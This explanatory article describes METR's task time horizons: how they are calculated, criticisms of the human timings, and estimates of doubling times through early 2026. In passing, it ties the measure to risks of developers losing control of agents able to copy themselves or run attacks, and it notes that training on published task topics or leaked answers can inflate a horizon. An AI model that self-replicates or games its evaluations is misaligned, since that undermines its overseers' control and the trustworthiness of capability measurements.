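# Task time horizons as a measure of AI takeoff

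## What does a task time horizon measure, and why use it to follow AI takeoff?

A task time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a chosen success rate, where a task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. In that series, the horizon of the most capable agents has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026. Researchers, forecasters and investors use time horizons to judge how quickly AI is approaching and passing human ability.

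An AI agent is a model together with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line. The scaffold carries out each step the model picks and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. A task is a self-contained piece of work with a clear test of success. Its human completion time is how long a skilled person without prior context takes to finish it, and an agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that pass the test. METR, which posts its measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the 50% horizon as the human completion time at which it would predict the agent to succeed half the time. METR estimates this time from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures.

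Suppose a shop changes its accounting software and needs a small program to convert its old order records. A freelance programmer who has never seen the shop's files needs an hour to write it, so the human completion time is one hour. If an AI agent tries many jobs that take people about an hour and finishes half of them, and does better on shorter jobs and worse on longer ones, its 50% horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is the job length at which it succeeds four times in five. That length is shorter, perhaps ten or fifteen minutes.

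The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon of the best available agent doubles. The summary of *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with a co-author of METR's first paper on horizons, put the best models of the day at tasks of an hour. Seven months earlier the figure had been roughly 30 minutes, and seven months before that 15 minutes. The doubling time over that stretch was seven months. (The hour itself is long out of date.)

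### Why takeoff needs a yardstick

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The main dispute is over its speed, which matters because a takeoff spread over decades would give governments and companies time to notice and correct mistakes, while one lasting a few months might not. METR gives a similar reason for its work, arguing that the world needs warnings before the danger is obvious because by then events could move too quickly for people to respond.

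But speed is the change in some quantity per unit of time, and ability has no natural unit. Two people can agree on everything that AI systems did last year and still disagree about whether progress was fast, if one measures it by exam scores and the other by company profits.

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor measure of AI progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon learn to ace a new benchmark, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Someone who studied the scores of 2013 might have guessed how well computers would recognise speech in 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. High scores were also a poor guide to how useful a model was. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading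 comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the 50% horizon, adds that some benchmark makers deliberately pick the questions on which current models do worst, which biases any comparison with people. The paper instead orders tasks by how long they take people to complete. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on one scale, even if they come from different tests. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. No ordinary benchmark includes both questions easy enough for GPT-2 to answer and questions challenging for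 the later models.

A time horizon is also easier to interpret than a score of 70% on a programming benchmark, because anyone who has hired a programmer has some idea of what a day of programming is worth.

The horizon has grown fairly regularly, which is its most important feature for tracking takeoff. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and they noted signs of faster growth from 2024. They trust this growth rate more than the horizon measured for any single model. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for models, so a test set that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon together and barely changes the growth rate.

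Forecasters have adopted the measure. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and disputes this verdict in *Against the METR graph*. In his view, the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people, so the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that famous charts of a coming fast takeoff often rely on time horizons and METR's data. Using figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap is widening.

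Some of these objections are more serious than others. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would still have the same slope, and at one doubling every 207 days, the dates people read off it would move by less than two years. A widening gap between measured horizons and horizons on real work would be more serious, because the slope, which people use to follow takeoff, would then be wrong for real work.

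### From "t-AGI" to METR's paper

The idea of grading AI by human time predates METR's data, and Kwa and colleagues credit it to Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Ngo proposed a continuous scale for AGI because he thought it was a mistake to treat it as a single threshold. On his scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

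Ngo also gave reasons why longer tasks should be harder. Staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it drifts from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather fewer examples of them. Ngo extends the scale to groups by defining a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he describes superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working for a year.

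METR's measure uses the same scale as Ngo's but is narrower in nearly every other way, as shown by comparing Ngo's examples with some of METR's first test tasks.

| Time a person needs | Ngo's examples | Similar test task in Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question, recognise an object in a picture | Pick the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) |
| 1 minute | Look up a fact, justify an opinion | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia (1 minute) |
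| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient | Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours) |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write a new operating system | None |
| 1 year | Basically everything | None |

Ngo's t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking. An agent with a 50% horizon of t only has to complete, to a fixed standard, half of a set of software and research tasks that take people time t. Kwa and colleagues could measure this much weaker condition, using tasks that took up to about 30 hours, but they warn that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks would not necessarily be a 1-month AGI. METR's later update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model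 capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A commenter on Ngo's post raised an objection that applies equally to METR's version. He compared summarising a 10,000-page book with doing original research on a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), each of which would take a person a month. He expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought the research was beyond language models altogether, because the researcher spends the month building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. On this view, how long a task takes matters less than the kind of work it involves. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than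 people would otherwise guess. He also doubted that AI would soon match the summary an expert could write in a month.

In the comments, Ngo made what he called a haphazard guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every five and a half months. METR later measured a doubling time of about seven months for its narrower quantity, so the guess was decent. Another commenter expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AI would increasingly take over AI research.

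METR is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it has about 30 people and began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to form it. METR says it aims to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. It relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it accepts a large amount of free access to their models. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its interest in danger explains its choice of tasks, because an agent that can complete a long software project by itself is closer to being able to copy itself or run an attack without help than a model that answers questions well.

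### What a horizon is not

The chart of horizons against release dates reached many people who had not read the paper. Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, complaining that people were "reading too much into the graph". In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote a note for METR on the misreadings he saw most often, and METR's page of measurements covers many of the same points.

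Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can run by itself. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, because it often writes in one go what a programmer builds up in stages, and it has less to look up. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

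An agent can succeed half the time by always completing half of the tasks and never the rest, or by having an even chance at every task. METR found something in between for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded in every attempt at about a third of them, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

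Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record. The imprecision matters less for the trend, because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands and an error of one or two doublings is small by comparison.

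A two-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do all intellectual work that takes a person two hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. For example, Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

For the same reason, nobody can turn a horizon into a share of jobs. An eight-hour horizon covers a day's work for a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, but most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Second Thoughts traces to this confusion a popular misreading that METR's paper had confirmed AGI would arrive within five years. Kwa and colleagues' projection was narrower. If the trend held and carried over to real work, AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

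Even within software, a horizon of several hours does not mean an employer can hand every shorter task to an AI. In the note for METR, Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

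The last misreading is to add up the lengths of separate tasks. If an agent solves 1,000 separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Searching a text of ten million words for a few hidden phrases doesn't count as one long task either, since many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a portion. A clear example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Without this rule, anyone could lengthen a horizon by stringing short jobs together, and the figure would no longer reflect the coherence over time that Ngo had in mind.

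A single time horizon does not show how often an agent has to succeed before its work is useful, how closely the test tasks resemble the work people care about, or what the agent costs to run. It also does not show what human completion time could mean for work that no person can do, or whether time horizons will keep doubling at the same rate once AI does much of the research behind new models.

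## How is a time horizon calculated?

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of test tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human completion time. Kwa and colleagues described this procedure in 2025, and METR still uses it, now with more tasks.

### The tasks

The tasks come from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks in the 2025 paper | Tasks in TH1.1 (January 2026) | Human completion time | Content |
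|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning research |
| Total | 170 | 228 | | |

Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). In one nine-minute example, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The RE-Bench tasks are closer to research. In one, the agent must predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments.

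METR wrote SWAA (software atomic actions) because even the shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which is too long for measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3. A typical SWAA question lists four file names and asks which file is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote 71 questions before trying any model on them, so that it couldn't favour or handicap the models, and then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

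A program scores every task. Some tasks allow partial scores, so METR sets a pass mark for them. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants also had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Timing people

METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt test tasks so that it can time them. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and sound to prevent cheating.

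According to the paper that introduced HCAST, which Witkin quotes, baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus performance bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus, for completing a task, was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. Another, for completing it fastest, was the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

The other two collections were timed differently. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR counts each of these tasks as eight hours long. METR's own employees answered the SWAA questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much error when a task takes only two seconds.

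In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. People's times on the same task tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' results better. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

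METR leaves out the failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or being assigned a task outside their field. The pay scheme also made it profitable to guess quickly or give up and move on to an easier task. But leaving out failures also excludes people who were slow, such as someone who would have needed 12 hours but quit after six. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect that their times for long tasks may be too short, which would make models look worse than they are.

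The researchers had no usable human completion times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated those times from informal trial runs and from the times of similar tasks.

### From agent runs to a horizon

The agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in the procedure METR now describes on its measurements page. Each run has a limit on time and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Staff check the runs for cheating, and the agent's success rate on the task is then the share of runs that pass.

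Some tasks are very similar to each other. One family consists of crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make a small crossword is more likely to succeed at a larger one. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then has four times the influence of a task that stands alone, instead of the 16 times it would have if every task had equal weight.

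The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the task's human completion time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p equals σ(0), which is one half. This is why h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of t subtracts β from the number inside σ.

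Suppose an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the number inside σ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the predicted success rate is about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives −1.2 and a success rate of about 23%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place the difficulty of questions and the ability of students on one scale. Exam designers estimate a question's difficulty from students' results, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty in advance from the human time. This gives a result in minutes and hours, but it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount.

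That assumption fails over part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve fitted to the data to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Increasing a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range quickly partly because of the scale used to measure them.

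The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, which can make it cross 50% at a much longer task length. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changes only improved its record. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

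### The confidence interval and the trend

METR calculates confidence intervals for its time horizons with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on the particular data collected. In each round, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the horizon from this new test set. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval often extends a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the horizon varies with the selection of tasks.

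To find the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, which they calculated from the slope as 207 days.

### What METR changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, its current task suite. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. The larger suite still narrowed the intervals around the time horizon estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

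METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better under Vivaria, but the move explains little of the change in horizons.

The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days. The growth rate is still more stable than any single horizon.

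METR made another correction on 3 March 2026. Its fitting software had included regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values that is meant to keep a fitted curve from following noise. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For a strong model, most test tasks are shorter than its horizon and little data constrains the far end of the curve, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, had less effect on those of earlier models, and raised most 80% horizons.

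### Can the human times be trusted?

The calculation depends on the human times, which Witkin considers the worst part of the method. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, to attempt HCAST tasks. He estimates that this produced about three successful times per task, many from the same people. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a group to software engineers, let alone to humans in general.

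He also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour while timing them. Only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus, so most baseliners could earn more by working slowly.

The baseliners were also new to the work. When METR gave them real problems from its own code, they took five to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes. Witkin concludes that the human times are inflated, possibly by a lot, and that this inflates the horizons too.

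METR gave no comment for his essay, but its publications address most of these points. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. The test on METR's own code gives this reading some support, though it had only five problems. The agents' results were consistent with the baseliners' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

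Pay could have biased the recorded times in either direction. Someone who was going to succeed could earn more by working slowly, which would lengthen the recorded times. Someone who was struggling could earn more by giving up, which would remove slow attempts from the data. Nobody has measured either effect. In his note for METR, Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster, and estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He thinks applying the same convention throughout matters most.

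Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper have solutions that models could have found in their training data. METR later recalculated its horizons without the 34 tasks in TH1.1 that it lists as public. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon. METR removed a smaller share of HCAST than Witkin thinks could be affected, so its check only partly addresses his concern.

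### Do errors in the human times change the trend?

Overestimating human completion times would not change the doubling time if it lengthened every horizon by the same factor. Witkin argues that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. An expert can't answer a three-second question much faster than anyone else, but might finish an eight-hour project in two hours. If so, METR has overestimated the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, and progress has been slower than it calculated.

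Kwa replies that such errors matter little because the tasks vary so widely in length. The longest are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and when METR simulated random errors in the human times, the trend barely changed.

Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is almost 12 doublings. If METR had overstated o3's horizon by a factor of five and got GPT-2's right, a little over two of those doublings would be spurious, and the doubling time would be roughly 260 days instead of 207, which is still fast. The same error matters more over a shorter period. TH1.1 has about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and losing the same number would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to around 200. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a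 systematic error in estimating them could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR's confidence intervals do not include uncertainty in the human times, because the bootstrap treats each time as exact. Witkin said that intervals for the human times would be enormous, and that the sample was too biased to calculate them properly. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, lacked some of the raw data and also treated the human times as known. It warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow.

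*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, filled part of this gap. It included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons and doubling times. This uncertainty came from tasks with few successful attempts, from failed attempts, and from tasks where METR had only an estimate.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons were less stable:

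- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The 14% is modest, but it covers only random error. If METR's whole pool of baseliners is unusually slow or fast, the factor of 2.3 is the better guide.

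Random noise in the human times, by contrast, probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four, so it has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this noise might cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Nobody has yet combined this correction with the upward correction for failed attempts, so it is unclear whether the measured horizons are too long or too short overall.

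Witkin went further in a reply to a reader on the site of Transformer, which published his essay. He wrote that the graph should not change anyone's views at all, because it is too noisy to show how fast AI is improving. The November reanalysis is good evidence that errors in the human times don't make it that noisy, since none of its corrections changed the doubling time much. But the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical baseliner, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

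## How fast did horizons grow up to early 2026?

The 50% horizon of the best available agent grew from two seconds in February 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or one every six months on average, but growth has been faster since 2024. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 207 days, depending mainly on which years they cover.

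| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Predates the March 2026 fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | Yes |
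| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours | No |

GPT-2's figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, because METR did not test pre-2023 models on TH1.1. The next five come from the table METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026, so some differ from the older suite's figures quoted earlier.

The March fix shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, so Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. The fix has less effect on the doubling time, because cutting 20% from the latest horizon removes about a third of a doubling, out of six and a half since GPT-4.

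The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee reported in April 2026, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The agent solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The table stops at Claude Opus 4.6 because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on TH1.1, and the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, probably exceeded 16 hours.

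### The competing doubling times

The line that METR fits to the record-setting horizons gives a different doubling time for each starting year.

| Models included | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 (original paper) | 207 days (166 to 240) | – |
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
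| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's TH1.1 figure for the whole period uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new ones for all later models. The doubling time was the same, but the points lay slightly further from a straight line.

Most other 2026 estimates put the doubling time between three and a half and four and a half months. In his January note for METR, Kwa estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also gives three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, as a midpoint between three and four months. Its author says the three-month figure comes from 2025 models alone and the four-month figure from 2024 and 2025 models. METR's table has nearly the same two values, but its 89 days is for models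 since 2024 and its 131 days is for models since 2023.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

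### Why the start date matters

Horizons grew unevenly, so a trend line that starts earlier averages slow periods with fast ones. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes. GPT-4o reached only about five minutes in May 2024. Eleven months later, o3 reached two hours.

Time horizons doubled 6.5 times in the 32 months between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is about five months per doubling. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was hardly better than the first, so counting from it gives nearly the same number of doublings in a little over 24 months, or less than four months each. For the same set of agents, starting the count eight months later shortens the doubling time by about a quarter.

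METR's fitted lines use more models than this two-point calculation, but still so few that the slope depends heavily on the earliest and latest ones. A line that starts in 2024 gives the shortest doubling time because it begins at the end of the flat stretch, just before the steepest rise.

Growth has been uneven since then too. From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon doubled about every two and a half months. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every five months. It then more than doubled in under three months with Claude Opus 4.6.

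### Did the trend break in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues already suspected in their original paper that horizons had begun growing faster. o3's horizon was further above their long-run trend line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006), and a line fitted to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. But only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so they had little confidence in the trend for those years.

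The speed-up appears on both of METR's task suites, so the change of tasks can't be the only cause. On the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days for the whole period to 109 days since 2024. Switching to TH1.1 shortens it by only another 20 days, to 89. METR still treats the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval shows what an entirely new set of tasks might give and the two suites share most of their tasks.

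Kwa and colleagues also measured horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, and found a doubling time of about 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. This is probably too short. The people who estimated the human times assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated the times for the easiest repairs most. This makes the horizons of the earlier, weaker models look too short, so growth looks too fast.

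Noise is a stronger objection, at least to trends over a few months. *How to game the METR plot* notes that progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published the topics of these tasks, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar work, even unintentionally. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. It points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

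However, overlapping intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike.

Noise does not easily explain a whole year of faster growth. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, they would have reached a little over three hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6's interval starts at five hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks and with a correction for noise in the human times. The four curves that gave a result produced estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The old rate could still be right if METR greatly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, but if it also underestimated Claude Opus 4.6's, the two errors would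 partly cancel.

The 80% horizon gives the sceptics better support. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw it stand still after GPT-4, rise rapidly to o3, and then return to its earlier pace. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon went through about two and a half doublings and its 80% horizon only about one and a half. Because the two had previously grown together, another commenter's friend suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, and a reply reported that some METR staff thought so too. But in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant wrote that estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

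Measuring tasks in human time probably exaggerates the speed-up in 2024 as well, because horizons that year passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that task length makes little difference. This can't explain the fast growth in 2025, when the horizon rose from one hour to more than five, with a doubling time of less than four months.

### Dating the break

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests whether two joined straight lines fit the record-setting horizons better than one. Two lines can always fit at least as closely, so the post compares the two fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Two lines scored better, and the author still preferred them after repeatedly removing a random fifth of the models.

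The fit put the break in February or March 2024. In a resampling test reported in the comments, half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% were from the start of 2023 or earlier. One commenter had warned that the location of such a break is often unstable. Another thought the criterion was arbitrary and preferred to state the odds of a break in advance, then update them on the data.

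The date matters because reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are an obvious explanation for the faster trend. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, so reasoning models can't have started the trend if it began that spring. But the author also drew separate lines for models with and without reasoning, instead of splitting the data by date, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the faster growth.

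Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the same idea on more data. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures:

- METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, on a logarithmic scale
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems

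Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked its predictions against the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is stricter than comparing how well the curves fit the data used to make them. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

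On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted progress best. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

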